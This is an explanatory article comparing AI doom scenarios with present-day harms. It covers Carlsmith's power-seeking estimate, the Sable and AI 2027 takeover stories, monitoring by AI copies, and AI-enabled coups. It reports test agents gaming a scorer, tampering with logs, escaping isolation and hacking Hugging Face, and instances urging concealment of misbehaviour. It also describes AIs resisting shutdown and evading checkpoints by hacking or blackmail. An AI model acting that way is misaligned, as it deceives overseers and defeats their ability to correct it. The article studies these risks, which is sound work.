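# Dystopian scenarios of AI compared with its present-day harms

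## What the scenarios are and how the dispute began

Dystopian scenarios of artificial intelligence (AI) describe possible futures in which AI leaves people dead, under permanent rule or without influence over their own societies. In some, a machine escapes human control, while in others people use machines against other people, as when a clique seizes a government, a state watches every citizen or a small group builds a weapon. AI also already causes harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had collected up to the end of August 2026, which involve harm to people's rights, physical safety and economic assets. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have disagreed about whether the possible catastrophe or the present harm should come first. Some of the disagreement is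 about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same few words for different things.

### The vocabulary

A present-day harm is damage that AI systems already in use are doing to identifiable people or institutions. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, gives the example of racially biased software that recommends criminal sentences. A risk is a harm that may or may not happen. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the usual definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely event can still be a large risk if it would be severe enough.

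Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses them. Stories of machine takeover usually depend on one or the other, while stories in which people do the harm often don't.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell in illustrating it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful, such as working malware. Severe enough misalignment leads to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that act against their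 interests.

The dispute starts with how to define the scale of harm. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a national or global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is supposed to be worse, but writers disagree about what qualifies. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord includes human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. A dystopia here is a lasting social order in which people survive but most have lost their freedom or their say over the future. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge this broader usage but propose that existential risk should primarily mean extinction because, they observe, public discussion is mostly about that.

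Suppose a government uses AI to read every message and identify every dissident, and can never be removed. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction, but the narrower definition would not, because billions of people would go on living. Swoboda and colleagues list accidents, misuse (mainly involving weapons of mass destruction) and AI with goals that conflict with human interests as routes to existential catastrophe, but they don't mention permanent tyranny by human beings. That is reasonable in a paper about extinction. But anyone who adopts the definition and then asks how much a government should spend on existential risk has excluded tyranny from that spending without giving an argument. Ord's definition suits a discussion of dystopias better.

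A drawback of the word "dystopia" is that it contains a judgement about what makes a society bad, whereas an observer could in principle check whether humans had gone extinct. Sohl-Dickstein, for example, imagines a world in which AI systems run companies and government agencies and humans become passive passengers. He would regret this, but he is not sure it counts as a dystopia and thinks it could be good for humanity in many ways.

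The probabilities that people quote, often called p(doom), are also loosely defined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 1 in 4 chance that things go "really, really badly". The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) repeats the figure. A safety researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The two figures can't be directly compared, because Amodei's covers an unspecified range of bad futures, while the researcher's covers only human extinction within ten years.

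### Who ends up with the power, and how fast

The scenarios are easier to tell apart by who holds power at the end and how fast the change happens than by their names. Who ends up with power determines whom a society has to guard against. A slow change leaves time to respond, but there is no single moment when people have to act.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) compares two well-known stories of machine takeover, one sudden and one gradual. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI escapes and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each of a series of models helps to build the next, until one of them secretly makes its successor even less loyal to humans. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, finds the gradual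 story much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability.

| Scenario | Who ends up with the power | Sudden or slow | A present-day harm of a similar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to a superhuman AI | AI systems | Either | AI agents break out of tests and into other organisations' computers |
| AI-enabled coup: a few people seize power with AI in place of human supporters | A few people | Sudden | A few companies dominate the AI market |
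| Stable totalitarianism: total rule that none of the usual causes of a regime's fall can end | A state | Mostly slow | People lose their privacy |
| Attack with a weapon that AI helped to build | A rogue group, with power to destroy but not to govern | Sudden | Criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks |
| Gradual disempowerment: AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture | Nobody in particular | Slow | People who rely on AI think less critically |
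| Accumulative risk: many smaller harms interact until society cannot recover from a shock | Nobody | Slow, then sudden | False content and biased decisions wear away trust |

The scenarios in the table could happen together. Sohl-Dickstein expects variants of many such dangers to materialise at the same time, and asks readers to imagine the resulting chaos instead of singling one out.

The matches in the last column also vary in quality. The evidence for some is solid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of tasks). But the same report offers only early evidence that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Market dominance is the loosest match, since a company with most of the customers has not seized power.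 It is in the table because a coup of this kind would require control of the strongest systems.

### Two existing classifications

Barak starts from the end and works backwards. He supposes that within a decade or so the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have led there. His answer, from July 2026, is five families of scenarios, which can overlap:

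- catastrophic misuse, through cyberattacks or through biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- catastrophic misalignment and loss of control;
- concentration of power among a few people, either because extreme inequality splits the population into a permanent underclass and overclass or because bad actors turn democracies into authoritarian states;
- a geopolitical shift that lets authoritarian countries dominate democracies;
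- a "hot mess", his catch-all for a disaster with many contributing causes and no single one to blame.

Bengio's team instead sorts risks by cause. The first category, malicious use, covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of AI and consist of effects on the labour market and human autonomy.

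The two methods group harms very differently. The report puts a romance scam and an engineered pandemic in the same category because a person intends harm in both cases. It puts a chatbot that invents a fact and an AI that nobody can switch off together in another. Each category includes harms ranging from nuisances to catastrophes. Barak lists only catastrophes, so the scam and the invented fact do not qualify, except perhaps as part of the "hot mess" scenario.

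Barak's scenarios and the 2026 report differ most on human rulers. Two of Barak's five families, the coup and the surveillance state, are about people who dominate other people, and the 2026 report has no section on either. The 2025 edition came a little closer. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists market concentration and a global divide in AI research among that edition's systemic risks.

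Such a reader would also miss much of the present-day harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio's team dropped all four in 2026, when it narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its stated reason is that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, assess the broader effects. Barak's omissions are more personal, since he concentrates on the United States partly because he lives there. A classification written in Nairobi or Beijing would probably not give American decline a family of its own.

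### From the letters of 2023 to the bills of December 2026

The public dispute began a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could criticise the industry freely. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included heads of leading AI companies and, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, academics, politicians and people from civil society. Critics targeted this statement, which named only extinction, whereas the March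 letter had mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control.

Critics responded within weeks. In June 2023, at the human rights conference RightsCon, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described the talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the effort to go into known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the erosion of privacy, and an editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument. Some critics worked in the industry, including Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that current issues deserved full attention. A person's employer therefore did not reliably show which side they were on.

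In April 2024, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said that it also drew attention away from more important things. Someone can accept either objection without the other, because the likelihood of a catastrophe doesn't determine whether discussing it draws attention away from other concerns.

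Governments changed their emphasis, at least in the names they chose for their AI summits. Britain called the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Its declaration said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, though it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. France called its meeting in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. India called the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. A briefing by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dates it to 16–20 February 2026. But the names are weak evidence of priorities, since the report that Bengio's team published for the Delhi meeting that same month was the edition that narrowed its scope to frontier risks.

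Warnings of AI catastrophe returned to the news in September 2026. Over the summer the public had learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The Anthropic researcher then resigned and, as Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* recounts, the heads of AI companies called for a collective slowdown. Scripps News carried Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) on 17 September, and the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) followed six days later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

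The critics repeated their 2023 arguments and added some new ones. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable forecasters. The left-wing magazine *Jacobin* published both sides in the same month. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, objected to the habit on the left of dismissing such alarm as "criti-hype", an exaggeration that benefits the technology companies. Marcetic (2026), in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*, took the other side, arguing that overstating AI's powers itself causes present-day harm because it encourages armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready.

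Others have taken a middle position. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects talk of machines with their own motives but accepts that software can do terrible damage without any. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but he feared they would then discuss nothing else and neglect issues such as what AI will do to jobs.

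By then the argument had moved into politics. In September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, replied in an open letter of 13 October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The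 figure does not show which fear moved them, since voters who object to data centres may be worried about electricity bills or about superintelligence.

As of 4 December, three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress, one of them still a discussion draft. Under all three, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. The strictest bill would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain in capability. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In its March legislative framework, however, it set out different priorities, asking Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels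 of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with that framework, but that it may be hard to do so and still convince voters that the law addresses all their concerns.

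## Loss of control to a superhuman AI

Some people want to slow the growth of AI capability, which the strictest bill before Congress would allow, partly because they fear that humans could not correct an AI much more capable than themselves. The argument behind this fear predates today's systems and doesn't assume that the AI is conscious or hates anyone.

### The argument and its premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for this scenario. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas did, so an AI that pursues the goal its makers gave it may do things they never intended.

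The next premise concerns instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing only as a means to something else. An AI can't finish its task if it stops running, so nearly every final goal gives it a reason to keep itself running. It also has a reason to acquire resources, improve its own abilities and stop people from changing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

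An AI's capability may also grow fast. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it, so each round would speed up the next. If people notice an AI doing something they didn't intend and try to switch it off or retrain it, the AI has a reason to resist. If it is far more intelligent than they are, it can foresee what they will try.

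Critics have attacked every one of these premises. Melanie Mitchell, for instance, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. But a system can understand a value without acting on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win. Training on human writing and human feedback might still instil decent values, but whether it does depends on the training, and intelligence alone won't guarantee it.

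The premise about instrumental goals establishes that power would help an AI achieve its goal, but it doesn't establish how hard the AI will pursue power. An AI whose task ends in an hour has little use for a data centre next year, and an AI that is sure to be caught has nothing to gain from trying. Carlsmith therefore argues that the danger depends on a system's time horizon and circumstances as well as its objectives. He still worries because a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike an ordinary accident such as contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

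Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This is good evidence that the human brain isn't the upper limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show when software will surpass the brain. His version of the argument doesn't depend on a sudden explosion of intelligence. Such an explosion would matter mainly because it would leave people less time to learn from early failures.

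### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the argument. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He divides the catastrophe scenario, which runs to 2070, into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

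| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
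| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures will have warned people |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Societies may recover even from damage on that scale |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

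Carlsmith says he is unsure about the third step. It requires both that safe systems be difficult to build and that unsafe ones look attractive to deploy, since nobody would knowingly market a plainly dangerous system. An unsafe system could pretend to be safe, but it would need to have goals that extend beyond deployment and to avoid detection, and he expects developers to look for this kind of deception. A more ordinary possibility is that a system is so profitable that a company convinces itself it can manage the risk, or that a rival is less careful. If safety raises costs or reduces performance, the careful company falls behind.

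The probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Someone who puts the third at 80% gets about 10%. Someone who thinks humanity would almost always recover from a trillion-dollar disaster, and so puts the fifth at 5%, gets 0.6%. A reader in 2026 may regard the first two steps as nearly settled, now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% raises the total to just under 10% without any change of opinion about safety.

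In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't say in it which steps had changed. He had never claimed much precision for the original figure. When he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The list of steps is more useful than the estimate because it lets two people find out where they disagree.

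Some readers thought the method itself lowered the estimate. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He objected that a chain of steps makes disaster seem to require many conditions, a point the forecaster Eli Lifland took up in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. One could also list what has to go right for the world to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That list might be long too, and multiplying the probabilities along it would make safety look improbable.

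Carlsmith accepts part of this. A catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps were false, so he treats the product of their probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. But he points out that a single guess can hide how many things must go wrong. He also recast the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he acknowledges, this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

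The most informative disagreement came from a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, who thought the overall risk was lower than Carlsmith did. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked them to estimate the probability of each of the six steps. They gave the first three 80%, 90% and 58%, which were higher than Carlsmith's figures, but gave the last three 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall figure was 1%. (The six numbers multiply to only 0.2%, because a group's average answers to each step don't have to multiply to the average of their totals.) So the superforecasters largely agreed that people will build powerful planning systems and will find it hard to make them safe, but they didn't expect such systems to take control from people. Carlsmith read their reasons and was not much persuaded.

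### Sable and AI 2027

The two best-known stories of how an AI might win differ greatly in how much they rely on each premise. Barak summarises both in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable comes to want to escape and steers its own training to strengthen that desire. After the escape and the virus, it uses the computing power it has gained to become more intelligent, and finally pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology that leave the Earth uninhabitable. In *AI 2027*, the crucial event happens inside a company, where one model sabotages its successor.

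| Premise | Sable | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals go wrong | One model acquires a desire to escape and reinforces it | Models grow less trustworthy from one generation to the next |
| Power is useful for the goal | The AI copies itself and tricks people into giving it resources | A model passes its own aims on to its successor |
| Capability grows fast | One AI makes a large jump | Each model speeds up work on the next |
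| People can't correct it | The AI is already outside their reach | People depend on AI to build and check AI |

The Sable scenario depends on the last two premises in their strongest form. A single escaped program has to design a working virus, deceive the people fighting it and then master technologies that don't yet exist, all before anyone stops it. The scenario fails if intelligence yields less power than that. *AI 2027* depends less on what any one model can do and more on people continuing to trust each new generation although they can no longer check it. That mistake seems to me easier to imagine, since a company under pressure from competitors could make it through a series of decisions that each look reasonable.

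The longer chain also gives people more chances to notice, and Barak expects warning signs on the way. One commenter on his essay, who admitted bias, thought *AI 2027* basically describes what will happen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Both stories assume an AI that hides a goal of its own. The closest thing to a real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three outsiders investigated the break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings from six days of work on OpenAI's premises.

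OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them worked in separate environments meant to isolate them from each other and the outside world. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they had developed a universal cheat for the exercises. They then spent days trying to make the scorer, the software that marks the answers, accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

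Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been the attackers, and moved to contain them.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. People often tell the story differently. Mounk, for example, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, describes agents that went online to look for solutions. An agent that works on the scorer is doing something more serious than cheating on an exercise by copying an answer, because it is interfering with how people judge it.

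This is strong evidence for the premise about goals. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the test rewarded a score, and the agents pursued the score. The incident partly supports the premise about instrumental goals, because the agents took access to another company's computers when it was useful to them. But the motive METR identified was limited to the test and included no wish to survive or plan for afterwards, so the incident is very different from the Sable scenario. As for correction, the problem in July was that OpenAI noticed late, which is little evidence about whether a far more capable system could defeat an attempt to switch it off.

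Readers discussing the report on LessWrong singled out one agent that declined to take part and described the activity in its reasoning as malicious. A critic there complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. METR wants deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. We would learn much more about the future from those findings than from the number of agents.

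Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is a made-up risk, fed by films, and about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. He is right that a break-in during a test doesn't show that extinction is likely. The comparison with aliens is less helpful, because people are trying to build superhuman AI.

### Barak's "bounded misalignment"

Barak published his essay on 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before the public heard of it. He argues that current models fail in a limited way, which he calls bounded misalignment. A model may follow the letter of its instructions and miss their spirit, or it may be so eager to finish that it breaks rules any user would have wanted it to keep. Both failures are related to the task. He thinks current models by and large don't pretend to work on a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He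 doesn't think lack of ability explains this, because an OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with a chain of reasoning whose summary alone ran to 125 pages.

If he is right, people can use AI to monitor AI. If each monitor catches half of all violations, ten monitors that fail independently would miss only about one violation in a thousand. But if the monitors share a hidden goal with the agent, none of them will report its violations, and adding more won't help. Even monitors without such a goal will tend to miss the same violations if they are copies of the same model, so ten of them would miss more than one in a thousand.

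One commenter objected that Barak makes the wrong distinction. An AI told to maximise profit might take power from its owners in order to carry out that task. An AI that cares only about its training rewards might behave perfectly, as long as obedience is the best way to get them. In the commenter's view, an agent turns against people when its aims differ even slightly from theirs, acting on the difference would benefit it, and nothing in its training, such as a firm habit of honesty, stops it. If so, the good behaviour of today's agents, which mostly have short tasks and little to gain, is weak evidence about agents that run for months with large budgets.

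Barak replied that he cares whether monitoring works. Developers routinely have one copy of a model monitor another, he said, and this works because each copy follows its own instructions, whereas a professor would be foolish to let one twin supervise the other's exam. Another reader brought up cases reported by OpenAI in which one instance had told another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Barak answered that these cases would not have come to light if collusion were widespread. His answer has some force, but detected cases alone cannot show that monitoring works, because they leave out any collusion that went undetected.

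The July attack fits Barak's description of motive well, but it fits his confidence about collusion less well, because hundreds of agents in separate environments joined forces. Still, those agents all had the same kind of task, while Barak's claim is about an agent and a monitor with different instructions. The attack doesn't show that a monitor would have joined in. Barak has said he would change his mind if models pursued the same long-term goals whatever role they were given, or if developers decided to run one AI with access to everything instead of many with narrow jobs.

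Barak expects that even bounded failures could be extremely harmful once AI does high-stakes work, especially AI research. He views successive models as one process that changes over time, and he doubts that its misalignment could stay exactly constant. Each generation leaves the next either slightly better or slightly worse aligned, and the change compounds. He is optimistic that developers can make the misalignment shrink, but he regards this as unproven.

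### How far intelligence yields power

Even a badly misaligned AI is only as dangerous as its power allows, and the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith about how much power it would have. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that talk of superintelligence confuses capability with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, and people can use it to strengthen their own position while deciding how much to entrust to it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama stresses material and political constraints. Even a perfectly designed power station, for example, can't be built without concrete, a site and permission.

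A popular argument that people could lose control to a superhuman AI is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent. Carlsmith shares the worry but finds the comparison far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and an uneducated human alone in a forest might do worse than a chimpanzee. He also concedes that some science requires laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, which no amount of thinking can replace.

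These points weaken the case that an AI could do anything it can think of. They do less to weaken the case for loss of control, because an AI would need only more power than the people resisting it, not unlimited power. People could do much of the work that an AI could not do itself. Carlsmith writes that it could get them to do so by paying them, promising them things, persuading them or blackmailing them. Permits would hinder an AI only as long as the officials issuing them could tell who was applying and why. Its copies might also coordinate better than any human organisation. It might even gain most of its power peacefully, by selling services people want, which would make this scenario similar to the slow loss of human influence.

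Other critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but argue that people would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Steven Pinker argues that people can avoid the threat of a doomsday computer by not building one. Blake Richards and co-authors point out that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would have as much reason to preserve humanity as humans have to preserve plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which is far off, and could use weapons of mass destruction only if it had access to them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

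Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence are nearly worthless, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack its way to anything it had not been granted. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. Part of this reply is true by definition, since they follow Bostrom in defining a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, including persuasion and planning. Anything that fits this definition will probably find a way round a human obstacle, but the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a system. A system that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at handling people might well fail at one of the checkpoints.

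The events of July offer evidence for both sides. Nobody gave the agents permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so AI can gain access that no human has granted. Schmidt's confidence that people would notice also looks too strong, given how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly through misuse.) On the other hand, these agents were far from superintelligent, people did find out, and the discovery led to investigations. Carlsmith allows for this kind of correction in giving his fifth step a probability of only 40%. He notes that accidents led several countries to turn away from nuclear power, and that societies have refrained from cloning humans even though some people would have benefited. Correction works best when failures get worse gradually and each one is visible. It fails if capability increases suddenly, or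 if an AI behaves well only until it no longer has to.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the remaining checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, more promising. People would have to recognise that the next system is the dangerous one, and then everyone able to build it would have to hold back. The danger may be hard to recognise, because models have gained new abilities unexpectedly and tools for reading their inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Nor did any leading laboratory hold back when the open letter of March 2023 requested a pause.

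The human frailty argument starts from these same weaknesses. It holds that AI becomes an existential danger only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, and that society has good reasons to combat those anyway, so it need not spend much on studying AI takeover. LeCun's description of the recent incidents as engineering failures is similar in spirit, and the failure of OpenAI's isolation in July gives it plenty of support. But Swoboda and colleagues object that if every careless delegation and missed warning counts as frailty, then all technological harm comes from frailty, and the advice to reduce it is too general to act on. Deciding which failings to work on first may require studying takeover in detail, since an engineer designing a better container for AI agents, for example, has to know what the agents might try.

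Experts are fallible too. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. A government trying to recognise the last safe checkpoint would probably consult both and get conflicting advice.

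## Power concentrated in a few people

Even an AI that follows every instruction, unlike the AI in takeover stories, could leave most people powerless if only a few people gave the instructions. Power is concentrated in this sense when a small group can decide what happens to everyone else and nobody outside the group can overrule or remove it.

Power could become concentrated in a few people in three ways. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize power illegitimately and use AI in place of human supporters. In the slow erosion of a democracy, an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another, so there may be no single day on which democracy ends. In economic dominance, which requires no plot, the owners of AI become so rich, and other people's work loses so much of its value, that the owners get their way on most things. A law against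 coups would do little about the other two, because erosion is often carried out through parliament and economic dominance could result from ordinary trade.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines both coups and the gradual erosion of democracy. It cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but established democracies have rarely suffered one. As examples of erosion, however, Davidson points to Venezuela and Hungary in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, but most observers regarded it as authoritarian by 2020, and Hungary has gradually lost checks and balances. This record suggests that, even without AI, elected leaders are a greater threat to an established democracy than generals are. *Toward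 Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that automated surveillance and censorship are already weakening liberal-democratic norms under many kinds of government.

### Why rulers need other people

The central premise of the coup scenario is that a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and that any of them can refuse. Boaz Barak, whose list of bad futures includes this one, illustrates how many people a dictator may need in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory. He writes that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the secret police.

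People may cooperate with a seizure of power that they don't support. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that the outcome of a military coup depends mainly on who soldiers expect to win. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues, so they side with the expected winner. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the generals are already behind them. Plotters also commonly call the senior officers together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If no one objects, each officer concludes that the others have agreed. A tenth of an army can win this way, even if most of the rest would have preferred the old government. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* similarly describes civilian officials as following the rules because they expect other officials to follow them.

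So the human check is weaker than it sounds, since a plotter needs few active supporters as long as everyone else stays passive. Holding on to power is harder. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers couldn't run the country without the people they had angered, and eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

If AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a ruler could ignore a strike. He would no longer need an ideology they could believe in, and he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him into office.

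How soon this matters depends on whose work the AI has to do. Replacing soldiers requires autonomous weapons and robots, and Forethought says the coups it describes would take AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Replacing clerks takes much less, and Barak thought in March 2026 that existing models were already at or near the level needed to do much of a tax agency's work. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI already spreading through many parts of democratic government, largely without the public's notice or consent. Officials will probably lose their power to refuse before soldiers do, which makes erosion a nearer danger than a robot coup.

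### Loyalty and access

To enable a coup, AI must be able to do the work, obey the plotters, and be better than whatever their opponents have. Forethought identifies three risk factors, which can reinforce each other.

The plainest scenario is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default, because legislators and the press would push for systems that obey the law. But the law is often unclear about who may give which order. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. It has trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but hasn't specified which comes first. A president could argue that the armed forces have always followed their commander-in-chief and that no drone has ever checked whether an order was legal. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president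 would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but that he wasn't confident its text forbids one.

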